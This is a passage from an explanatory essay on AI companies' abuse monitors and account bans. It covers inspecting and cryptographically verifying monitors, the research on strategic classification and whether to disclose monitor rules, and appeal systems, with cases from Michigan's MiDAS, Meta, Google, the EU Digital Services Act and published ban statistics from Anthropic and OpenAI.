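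Few defendants can use a right to inspect. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defence offices about DNA programs, facial recognition and similar tools. Interviewees struggled to find qualified experts who were available and willing to help, and their offices often lacked the money to hire any. Judges and jurors tended to accept the software's results uncritically. The study covers only the defence side, but surveys it cites make the shortage plausible. Nearly three quarters of county-based public defender offices exceeded the recommended limit on cases per lawyer.

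Several interviewees also said that prosecutors and companies withdrew the software evidence once a judge allowed close scrutiny. This can help the defendant in that case, but the program remains unexamined and can still be used against later defendants.

Inspection would work less well for many AI monitors. A neural network's code can be short and free of errors while the mistakes come from billions of learned parameters, which no expert can check just by reading them. The expert would have to run the model on test cases, which Adams said the company's terms would have prevented him from doing with TrueAllele. The expert would also want the training examples, which for an abuse monitor may contain other customers' private messages.

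### Proving that the operator followed its rule

If an operator checks only its own logs and claims that it treated every account alike, outsiders have to take its word for it. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes using cryptography to let an operator prove that it applied a rule it had fixed in advance, while keeping the rule secret. The procedure has four steps.

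1. Before using the monitor, the operator combines the full rule R with a long random number r and puts both through a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string. It publishes the string c = H(R, r), called a commitment, with the date.
2. When the monitor raises an alert, the operator records the account data x and the result y.
3. If the account holder challenges the alert, the operator gives her x and y and produces a proof of this statement: "I know an R and an r for which H(R, r) = c and R(x) = y."
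4. The account holder, or anyone helping her, runs a public program that checks the proof against c, x and y.

The commitment prevents the operator from later substituting another rule, because finding a second one that gives the same string is practically impossible. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess at the rule by hashing it and comparing the strings.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common design, the operator breaks the calculation into small arithmetic steps and encodes them so that a single wrong step would corrupt almost the entire encoding. The checking program looks at a few unpredictable points in the encoding, so a false proof will almost certainly fail. The operator also mixes in random values so that those points reveal nothing about R.

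For the user with the television, a valid proof would show that the operator had not invented a reason after banning her or applied a harsher rule to her than the one it had committed to. It would not show that the rule is sound or the data correct. The proof would be just as valid if the data wrongly counted one television as three devices, or if the rule flagged everyone from a particular country. If an analyst imposed the ban by hand, there may be no calculation to prove.

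Commitments could make the right to query a monitor more reliable, however. An operator could prove that each answer came from the same committed rule that raised the alert, so it couldn't secretly substitute a test copy that performs better. It could also prove that an account in another country would have got the same result, without revealing which factors did affect the result.

The amount of computing needed for a proof depends on the size of the model. For a rule as simple as the invented points system, an ordinary computer can produce a proof within seconds. Neural networks require far more computing because the proof has to cover all their calculations. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems are probably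 faster, but the model needs only seconds or less for such a run, so proving every result would still take a great deal of extra computing.

An operator needs a proof only when someone challenges an alert. The invented monitor in the opening section raised 10,890 alerts. If a tenth of them were challenged and each proof took 15 minutes, one machine could produce all the proofs in about 11 days. These proofs usually work with whole numbers, so the operator has to round the model's parameters. Unless the live monitor uses the same rounded version, an account close to the threshold could get one result from the monitor and another in the proof.

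### The least a hidden monitor can publish

An operator that allows none of these tests can still publish how often its monitor flags innocent accounts. It should break this rate down by group and state how many accounts it tested and when.

| Group | Innocent accounts tested | Wrong alerts | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Everyone else | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

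As in the opening section, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate among security professionals is much higher. Because the test included only 20 of them, their true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30% (95% confidence interval). The operator would have to test many more to show whether the problem with this group is moderate or severe.

Showing that a monitor has a very low error rate requires a very large test. If a monitor raises no wrong alerts in a test of n innocent accounts, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. The target in the opening section's example is to wrongly flag no more than one innocent account in 10,000. To show that its monitor meets this target, the operator would have to test about 30,000 innocent accounts without a wrong alert.

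How the operator decides which accounts are innocent also matters. If it counts only alerts reversed on appeal, it misses innocent people who gave up or never learned of the alert. Reviewers who don't know what the monitor decided should classify a random sample of accounts, including some it did not flag.

A published error rate can't show that a particular alert was wrong. But a security professional who knows that the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of innocent colleagues has a good argument for a human review, and the reviewer has a reason to ask for evidence beyond the alert. Both can use the test date to check whether the figures describe the monitor that raised the alert or, as with FST, an earlier version.

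## What disclosure costs the operator

Disclosing the rule behind a monitor's alerts can help people avoid them, because someone who knows what the monitor measures may be able to change the measurement and carry on with the conduct it was meant to catch. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. An operator can publish the monitor's error rate without helping anyone avoid an alert.

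### Changing the score but not the conduct

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but only until parents found out. Books are fairly cheap, so parents could fill an attic with unread ones, and the number would no longer predict much about how pupils would do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

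In their model, the operator publishes its rule, and each person then decides whether to alter their data before the operator applies the rule. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains them 2. A person therefore alters their data only if the alteration costs less than 2.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that gives each account a score and flags scores of T or more. Suppose avoiding the flag is worth B to the account holder, and lowering the score costs k per point. The holder of an account with score s has to bring it down to just below T, which is worthwhile only if

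> k(s − T) < B, or equivalently s < T + B/k

Lowering their score is worthwhile only for people in the band from T to T + B/k. People below T have no reason to change, and people above the band would lose more than they gained. If keeping an account is worth $500 to an abuser (B) and each point costs $50 in effort and lost proceeds (k), the band is 10 points wide.

The case for secrecy is strongest when evasion takes little effort and many abusers score just above the threshold. Abusers have more reason to study a published rule than innocent users, who rarely expect an alert. An operator also can't make a rule secret again once people have read it.

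This argument assumes that people will change only what the monitor measures, not the behavior it is meant to detect. A driver who learns the speed limit and slows down hasn't tricked the speed camera, because the camera measures speeding itself. But an AI company can't observe what its users intend, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as the wording of requests, which a user can change without giving up a harmful plan.

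### A worked trade-off

Suppose a monitor flags anyone who scores 70 or more. The scores of 100 abusers are spread evenly from 60 to 100, so the monitor flags 75 of them. The scores of 900 innocent people are spread evenly from 0 to 75, so it flags 60 of them.

Now suppose the operator publishes its rule, and each abuser can lower their score by up to 10 points. The 25 abusers who scored between 70 and 80 avoid being flagged, and 50 remain flagged. Innocent people don't try to lower their scores, because they don't expect an alert. But if they are flagged, they can write an informed appeal, and 80% of these appeals succeed.

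| | Rule secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers flagged | 75 | 50 |
| Innocent people still flagged after appeals | 60 | 12 |

The operator loses 25 detections and clears 48 innocent people. If each missed abuser does harm M and each uncorrected alert does harm W to an innocent person, publishing is better when 48W > 25M, or when M is less than 1.92 times W. A filter for promotional spam might meet this condition, since one more advertisement is a nuisance, while losing an account can put someone out of business. A monitor for biological weapons research would not, because a single missed abuser could do more harm than thousands of wrong bans.

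The result also depends on who wins appeals. The table gives the largest ratio of M to W at which disclosure is still worthwhile, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Detections lost | Innocent people cleared by disclosure | Largest ratio of M to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 | 48 | 1.92 |
| A fifth of the flagged abusers also win their appeals | 35 | 48 | 1.37 |
| Half of the flagged abusers also win | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
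| Appeals without any information would have cleared 18 innocent people anyway | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| The operator keeps the rule secret but tells flagged people what they are supposed to have done, and a fifth of the abusers win | 15 | 48 | 3.20 |

If abusers are good at appealing, publication soon does more harm than good. The last row is the most favourable to disclosure, even though some abusers appeal successfully. In this example the benefit comes entirely from better appeals, while most of the harm comes from letting abusers prepare, and an operator can improve appeals without helping abusers prepare. This result depends on innocent people being able to appeal as well with the facts of their own case as with the whole rule. That is plausible when the alert rests on a misunderstanding about what they did, but not when the rule itself is faulty.

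### How secrecy can hurt the operator

An operator that expects people to adjust can allow for it. In the example, it could publish a threshold of 60 instead of 70. Suppose innocent people now read the rule too and can lower their scores by up to 10 points. Everyone between 60 and 70 drops below the threshold, and the monitor flags 75 abusers and 60 innocent people, as it did when the threshold was 70 and secret.

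The operator has recovered its lost detections, but 120 innocent people have had to change their behaviour to avoid an alert. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that this kind of adjustment can also be unfair. As an institution makes its classifier more robust to gaming, the burden of passing it grows more for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones.

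If the operator sets the threshold at 60 but keeps it secret, nobody knows they need to adjust. The monitor then catches all 100 abusers but also flags 180 innocent people. With the published threshold it made 85 errors (25 missed abusers and 60 wrong alerts), and with the hidden one it makes 180. Among 1,000 people, secrecy raises the error rate by 9.5 percentage points.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the price of opacity. If f is the operator's rule and g is what people believe the rule to be, then

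> price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

where err(f, g) is the share of people whom the operator misjudges when it applies f and they have adjusted to g. In their model, everyone whose result depends on knowing the rule does worse under secrecy. That helps the operator if the person is an abuser and hurts it if the person is innocent. In the example there are 25 such abusers and 120 such innocent people.

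Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the results of more than twice the share of people that the operator would misjudge under a published rule. Secrecy can't correct more errors than the published rule makes, so if it changes more than twice that many results, most of the changes must be new errors. Secrecy can also reduce accuracy when fewer results change. In the example, it does so by changing 14.5% of results, which is less than twice the 8.5% misjudged under the published rule.

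They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from the American lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants who could alter details such as the loan amount. Applicants who didn't know the rule tried to infer it from decisions about other people. When they had only a few decisions to learn from, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 decisions each, the increase was still about 4 points, because many applicants changed their data in the right direction but stopped short of the threshold. Secrecy did the most harm to creditworthy applicants. When they saw few decisions, roughly half of those who would have succeeded under a published rule failed.

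In another simulation, with differently distributed data, secrecy made the classifier more accurate, so the price of opacity can be negative. There are also two reasons to expect it to be lower for abuse monitors than for lenders. First, the calculation assumes that the operator designs its rule for informed people and then keeps them uninformed. An operator that chooses a threshold of 70 and really keeps it secret doesn't make this mistake. Second, loan applicants prepare for the decision, whereas most users of an AI service never think about its abuse monitor. If the 120 innocent people ignored a published threshold of 60, the monitor would flag 180 innocent people whether the threshold was published or secret, and it would catch 25 more abusers if the threshold was secret.

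The operator also has to keep its classifier secret, and Hardt and colleagues warn that it may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse an operator that hides its current rule but whose earlier rules are known, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. In their model, people respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next. In the worst case, the operator makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if it published the current rule, or about ten times as many when γ = 0.9. This is a mathematical bound, and the researchers did not measure how often operators do this badly.

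### Evidence from experiments

Most of this research simulates how people respond, but *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya. The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app modelled on those that Kenyan lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone use. The app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them cash according to a rule based on that use, so they could earn more by changing their habits.

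According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, some weekly challenges used an ordinary rule and others used one designed to withstand manipulation, and the researchers varied how much they told participants about the rule. The manipulation-resistant rules performed better than the ordinary ones. *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from CDEP, a research centre at Columbia University, acknowledges that disclosure makes gaming worse and presents the method as a way to make robust decisions despite it. The experiment is good evidence that an operator can reduce the harm from transparency by planning for it. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, who have more at stake than the participants did and may have better means of hiding what they do.

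An operator can also publish part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies operators that announce a range of possible rules and privately choose one. It assumes that people are cautious and change their data only if this guarantees success under every rule in the range. If the operator in the example announced only that its threshold lay between 65 and 70, a cautious abuser would have to get below 65. Only those with scores under 75 could do so, and about 12 abusers would escape instead of 25. Hiding the exact threshold therefore has a similar effect to making scores harder to lower.

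A bolder abuser with a score of 78 might lower it only to 69 and get away with it. Caution makes sense for someone who would lose a valuable account, but much less for someone who can open another one the next day. The range will also lead some innocent people to make unnecessary changes.

Hikri and Rosenfeld tested their method on census records from Alabama, predicting whether people had jobs and simulating how those people would alter their data. When the researchers trained a classifier for full transparency and only afterwards made it ambiguous, its accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. Classifiers trained to allow for ambiguity became more accurate as the permitted range grew, but only up to a point, after which the extra range went unused in training. An operator that plans to keep part of its rule secret should therefore account for that secrecy when designing the rule.

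Moderate disclosure may also be fairer. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds in theory that when some groups can adapt more easily than others, the gap between them is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which simulated ride-hailing drivers with language models, found that the effect of disclosure depended on the rule the platform used to assign rides.

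None of these studies tested a working abuse monitor. They show that disclosure and secrecy can each make a classifier less accurate, but not which would do more damage at a company like OpenAI. Only the company has the data to estimate how many abusers score just above its threshold and how easily they could get below it.

### What an operator can disclose cheaply

In the model, disclosing information harms the operator if the information helps people outside the case find the threshold or shows them an easy way to get below it. Facts about an individual case, like those in the invented example of a specific notice to log4j, usually do neither.

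This protection is weaker if one unusual detail caused the alert, since any accurate description may reveal that detail. An abuser can also learn from what the notice leaves out. Someone who misused an account in five sessions and sees only two listed can infer that the other three may have gone undetected. The operator could say the list is incomplete, but it would be unfair to then uphold a ban because of sessions the account holder had no chance to explain.

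Operators can also disclose features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can freely change the length of a review, but removing a link may defeat the purpose of the spam. The researchers estimated how hard it is to change each of 15 features and trained a classifier that took these estimates into account. In simulations it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates were partly wrong. An operator with such a classifier could reveal that links count against a review and lose little accuracy.

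A feature that is hard for abusers to avoid can be just as hard for innocent people to avoid. It is hard to break into a computer without exploit code, but security professionals also need that code for testing. Publishing such a feature would explain the log4j alert, but not how to do the same lawful work without triggering another. Abusers also differ in what they can easily change, and a change that would ruin a lone spammer may be easy for a well-funded group.

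An operator can wait until after an alert to give reasons, so that abusers can't study them in advance. An abuser then has to get an account flagged to see each reason. But flagged people can pool what they learn. Suppose that the alert threshold is 70, that flagged accounts' scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 100, and that each notice describes the conduct precisely enough for abusers to estimate its score. The lowest of n flagged scores will be, on average, 30/(n + 1) points above the threshold. With one account the average gap is 15 points, so a single abuser learns little about where the threshold is. The average gap falls to 3 points if nine abusers share their notices, and to 1 point if 29 do.

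People already pool information about secret scores for legitimate reasons. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that asked the public to donate their data so it could reverse-engineer Germany's SCHUFA credit score. People without good contacts lose out. In the Prosper simulation, the researchers used the platform's real social network and let applicants see the results of their friends and friends' friends. One woman would have got her loan if she had not changed her data. But nearly everyone whose result she could see had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her data and was refused too. An organised group of abusers would probably do better than an isolated innocent user.

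Pooling is especially effective with counterfactual explanations, because each one marks a point close to the boundary between an alert and no alert. In the previous section's invented points system, connected devices and requests about exploit code both raise an account's score. Suppose one unverified user with three devices learns that 12 requests would not have caused an alert, and another with five devices learns the same about 7 requests. Together they can work out that two extra devices count as much as five requests, and predict that someone with one device could make 17 requests without causing an alert, although neither has tried it.

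People can copy a model from its explanations without seeing the model itself. If a rule adds up d weighted features, about d well-chosen explanations are enough to reconstruct its boundary, apart from rounding. A neural network's boundary is much more complicated and takes far more explanations to copy, but abusers may need only the part that covers their own kind of activity.

Limits on repeated queries address the same problem when people can test the monitor themselves. If a hidden threshold lies on a 100-point scale and someone can choose which scores to test, each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible thresholds. Three answers leave a range of 12.5 points, and seven leave less than one point. The 50 queries in Stewart's proposal would be far too many for a monitor this simple, which supports the decision to let only neutral testers query abuse monitors.

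A query limit for each account does little to stop someone with ten accounts. The operator could limit each verified person instead, but this would shut out people who have good reasons not to identify themselves. If a neutral tester runs the queries and reports only whether the alert was sound, the number of accounts matters much less. The flagged party then has to trust the tester to choose the right queries, and should at least be able to suggest some.

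## How appeals against account bans are decided

Once the operator has given its reasons and the flagged user has replied, an employee or a program at the company that imposed the ban usually decides whether the alert stands. The outcome depends on the facts and on rules that few users ever see. These rules determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, what the reviewer looks at, how long each side has, whether the ban stays in force during the appeal, and what the company has to repair if the user wins.

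### Burden of proof and fresh review

The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The invented monitor in the opening section flagged 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Suppose the operator bans them all, everyone appeals, and the evidence is inconclusive for 40% of each group, or 360 abusers and 3,996 innocent users. All of these users stay banned if they have to prove their innocence, and all are reinstated if the operator has to prove abuse. Putting the burden on users would make sense only if reinstating one abuser did more than 11 times as much harm as shutting out one innocent user. If the operator checked alerts before banning anyone, fewer of the inconclusive cases would involve innocent people, and the case for putting the burden on users would be stronger.

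The operator also holds the logs, while a banned user may be locked out of the account that contains the evidence. Someone accused of posting forbidden material can explain a particular post, but can hardly prove that they never posted any.

A reviewer who looks at a case afresh decides it as if nobody had decided it before, while a more deferential reviewer asks only whether the first decision was reasonable and may uphold a ban they would not have imposed. Even a fresh review achieves little without new information, so the reviewer needs the user's explanation and any supporting records. A program rerun on the same data will normally produce the same result, and a person who sees only the alert has little reason to disagree with it.

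Companies usually keep a ban in force during the appeal. This is easy to defend if the user may be carrying out an attack. But the company can often reduce the ban's harm to the user by letting them read and download old files while it blocks new activity. If the appeal succeeds, reopening the account doesn't by itself clear the user's record or replace lost income.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

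In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which compared benefit claimants' reports with records from their employers. It treated discrepancies as possible fraud, including some it had created by spreading a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who had earned money only before losing a job then appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

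MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The state demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state began to collect.

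Fraud means deliberate deception, which an accuser normally has to prove. MiDAS in effect moved the burden of proof to the claimant by treating a failure to reply as proof of fraud. This would have been risky even if the notices had reliably reached people, because people fail to answer official letters for many reasons other than guilt. A company creates a similar problem if it sends notice of a ban to the email account it has just closed.

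The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. It had made 40,195 findings by algorithm alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and about 85% of them were wrong. Employees had some part in another 22,589, of which about 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some mistakes, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases. The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

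The state refunded about $21 million, but by then some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began.

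### Meta's bans and the Oversight Board

Since 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users have complained that Meta, which owns both, banned them without cause. Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups. In July the BBC reported that Meta had accused three people of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, then restored their Instagram accounts after journalists raised their cases. The only evidence for most other complaints is the user's own statement.

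Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions on individual posts, and in June 2026 the Board decided its first case about a whole account. That decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted an image of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The account was approaching the number of strikes, or recorded violations, at which Meta bans accounts automatically. Meta banned it before then because its rules also allow a permanent ban for a single very serious violation.

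The Board upheld the ban. But Meta had chosen the case and the account holder made no statement, so it is weak evidence of how Meta treats someone who denies an accusation. Evidence on that came from more than 750 public comments. Many commenters wrote that Meta had never explained their bans or that they had been unable to appeal. Others reported losing an appeal within moments of submitting it. Many also denied ever posting anything related to child sexual exploitation, the offence Meta had accused them of. The Board called these experiences anecdotal, but they were consistent with complaints its members had been receiving since 2020.

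In response, the Board said companies should promptly tell penalised users which rule was applied, what the penalty is and how to appeal. Companies should also disclose whether automation or a government request played a part. Users should be able to look up and download their record of violations and follow a pending appeal. People with permanent bans should still have access to the reasons and the appeal process.

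The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. It wants companies to let users submit written reasons and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It considered this especially important when one violation is enough for a ban.

Companies should also publish how many strikes lead to each penalty. Meta listed the threshold for the same 30-day restriction as five strikes on one page and ten on another. Publishing these thresholds wouldn't help anyone avoid detection.

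The Board described the case as a pilot and offered these points as guiding principles for the whole industry, not as formal recommendations, so Meta did not have to accept or reject them. Meta answered all the Board's questions during the case. Board member McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, credits Meta with already working on some of the problems. Earlier in 2026, Meta introduced an AI assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content and what has happened to their appeals. But the Board does not yet have a mandate to accept account cases, so banned users still can't bring their own cases to it.

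### A mistaken ban at Google

Google admitted that it had mistakenly suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, a developer at Railway. On 28 November 2026 he reported that he could no longer use his Google account, including Gmail, Google Photos and the coding tool Antigravity. According to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, Google had told him that the account violated its policies and might be the work of a bot.

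According to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), Dunnagan later suggested that fraud detection had reacted to a trial-related gift that he activated after the account had been inactive for some time. Google has not confirmed this. If he is right, he could have explained the gift in a sentence, but the message contained only the monitor's conclusion and not the conduct that led to it.

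Senior people at Google noticed the case and had the account restored. As TechRadar points out, most banned users can't rely on that. Similarly, most people who are threatened on Instagram don't know anyone who works at Meta. Google's main response was to let more users clear alerts with a phone code. That won't help account owners who are wrongly accused of misconduct, because Google already knows who they are.

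According to Google's statement in NDTV Profit, the company doesn't delete emails, photos or files when it temporarily locks an account, so a successful appeal restores everything. The owner can't use any of it while the account is locked.

### The right to appeal in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, turns much of what the Oversight Board asked for into law. A company that suspends an account because of something the user posted must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the suspension, the facts behind it and the rule or law the user broke. It must also disclose whether the company used automation and explain how the user can appeal. It must be as precise as reasonably possible, and specific enough for the user to appeal effectively.

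These duties cover the consequence, the rule and the alleged conduct, but not the monitor's signals or thresholds. If someone else reported the user, the company must name that person only where strictly necessary. The law thus requires notice about as specific as an operator can usually give without exposing its method or source.

EU law requires online platforms, except the smallest, to accept complaints about a ban free of charge for at least six months after the decision. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide a complaint solely by automated means, although it may impose the original ban that way. For air-passenger matches, EU law requires human review earlier, before the data reach the police.

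The words "not solely" allow a weak form of review, in which an employee approves a computer's recommendation after a few seconds. The law also doesn't require the platform to lift the ban during the appeal.

A platform can also offer an appeal without letting users explain their case. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. The Commission made Meta's promises to improve its reporting and complaint systems legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It had opened the case in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026),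 so users may wait almost three years from then for the improvements.

Users win many appeals against moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives more detailed figures from the reports that very large platforms filed for July to December 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed 39.1% of the decisions. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. All these figures include removed posts and product listings as well as accounts, so they don't show how often users overturn a ban.

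Appealing can also carry a risk, because platforms may stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found that they did so about 1.65 million times in those six months, with YouTube accounting for more than 1.5 million. The rule spares reviewers many pointless complaints, but it is hard on users who received no proper reasons, because they may not know whether their objection has any merit.

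### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses the internal appeal, or doesn't want to use it, can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the act. According to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei's *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026), there are eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. Platforms pay the costs whoever wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees now encourage these bodies to decide many cases rather than decide them well. Prompt Media's *Cum te poți apăra, fără să mergi în instanță* (2026) explains that a body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complicated cases, and that neither side has to follow its decision.

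One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers large social media platforms. It asks the platform for the material that led to the decision and considers whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example of the process working as it should. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre reviewed the post, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike against the account. TikTok followed the recommendation.

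Few banned users get that far. By the end of March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts that it could consider, but platforms had supplied the material in fewer than 150 of them. Where they had, the centre ruled against the platform in about 35% of cases. In most of the disputes where they had not, the platform could not or would not produce the last piece of content that had supposedly broken the rules, sometimes claiming that it could not find it.

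If a platform doesn't respond to Appeals Centre Europe, the user wins by default, whereas under MiDAS the accused lost by staying silent. But Michigan could enforce its findings by taking people's wages, while platforms can ignore the centre's decisions. The law obliges them only to engage with the process in good faith. A user who wins by default gets no independent opinion on the ban and may not get the account back. The centre reports receiving messages from frustrated users every week, and it doesn't consistently learn whether platforms have carried out its decisions.

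The centre's next report covers October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping with the previous one by six months. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* gives its main results. The centre ruled against the platform in 74% of the nearly 5,000 cases where it could review the content, but many of these concerned harmful posts that platforms had left online. It made another 10,000 decisions by default, mainly about suspended accounts. Cooperation has improved somewhat, and the number of suspension cases the centre decided after seeing the content rose from about 10 in May 2026 to nearly 100 in September. Google cooperated least, supplying two of the more than 850 pieces of content requested.

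Defaults also affect the overall statistics for outside bodies. Maynard reports that these bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, and asks whether stronger cases or lax internal reviews explain the high rate. Defaults probably explain much of it. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided about 88% of its cases against the platform, counting defaults, but only 59% of those where it saw the content.

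Users accused of the worst offences may have no outside body to appeal to. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which was the subject of many of the comments to the Oversight Board. A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened in September and covers suspensions for illegal content, so it may be able to help some of these users.

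### Bans from AI services

AI companies also ban users on a large scale. Anthropic has published half-yearly figures starting with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). It later added figures for the first half of 2025 and the number of bans for the second half. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 appear in *Public Data. Public Sources* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that copies them from Anthropic's website. The latest numbers are from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

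| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and overturned about 25 times as many bans. The success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different kind of account. The totals include bans for misuse of the models and for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break them down.

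OpenAI publishes no comparable table, according to No AI Lockout. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material. Under the Digital Services Act, the company also files data on complaints and suspensions for users in the EU. The suspension figures include warnings, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

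A banned Claude user can still log in, but finds an appeal form instead of the usual service. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists the possible grounds for a ban in general terms: repeated violations of the usage policy, an unsupported location or other breaches of the terms. It doesn't commit the company to telling users what they did. Users can delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. An export can help a user prepare an appeal because it may contain the conversations that caused the alert. Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

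OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* is similarly non-committal. OpenAI "may" tell users why it took action against them, and "may" reassess its decision in light of new information. Users can appeal by email or through customer support. Neither company's page specifies who bears the burden of proof or whether someone new reviews the case, so the suspended researcher log4j, for example, can't know what they would have to prove on appeal.

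EU law may not fill these gaps. Anthropic maintains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the act. OpenAI accepts that users can challenge certain moderation decisions under the act's complaint rules, but its list of covered services for 2025 doesn't include the coding agent Codex. The EU has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The designation doesn't settle whether someone banned over their use of Codex has a right to an internal appeal, because the act's complaint rules were written for online platforms.

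Companies can decide appeals quickly when they choose to. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Advertiser Suspension Improvements* (2025) reports Google's claim that it resolves 99% of appeals from suspended advertisers within 24 hours and has cut wrongful suspensions by more than 80%. These figures are Google's own and concern paying business customers. A fast decision also doesn't prove that the appeal was properly reviewed, and some commenters reported losing their Meta appeals within moments.

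### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Anthropic's latest figures don't establish what share of its bans are wrong. The 42,000 bans it overturned equal about 11% of the appeals it received in that period and about 0.4% of its 11.4 million bans. It received about one appeal for every 29 bans, and nobody has published an independent review of the bans that users did not appeal.

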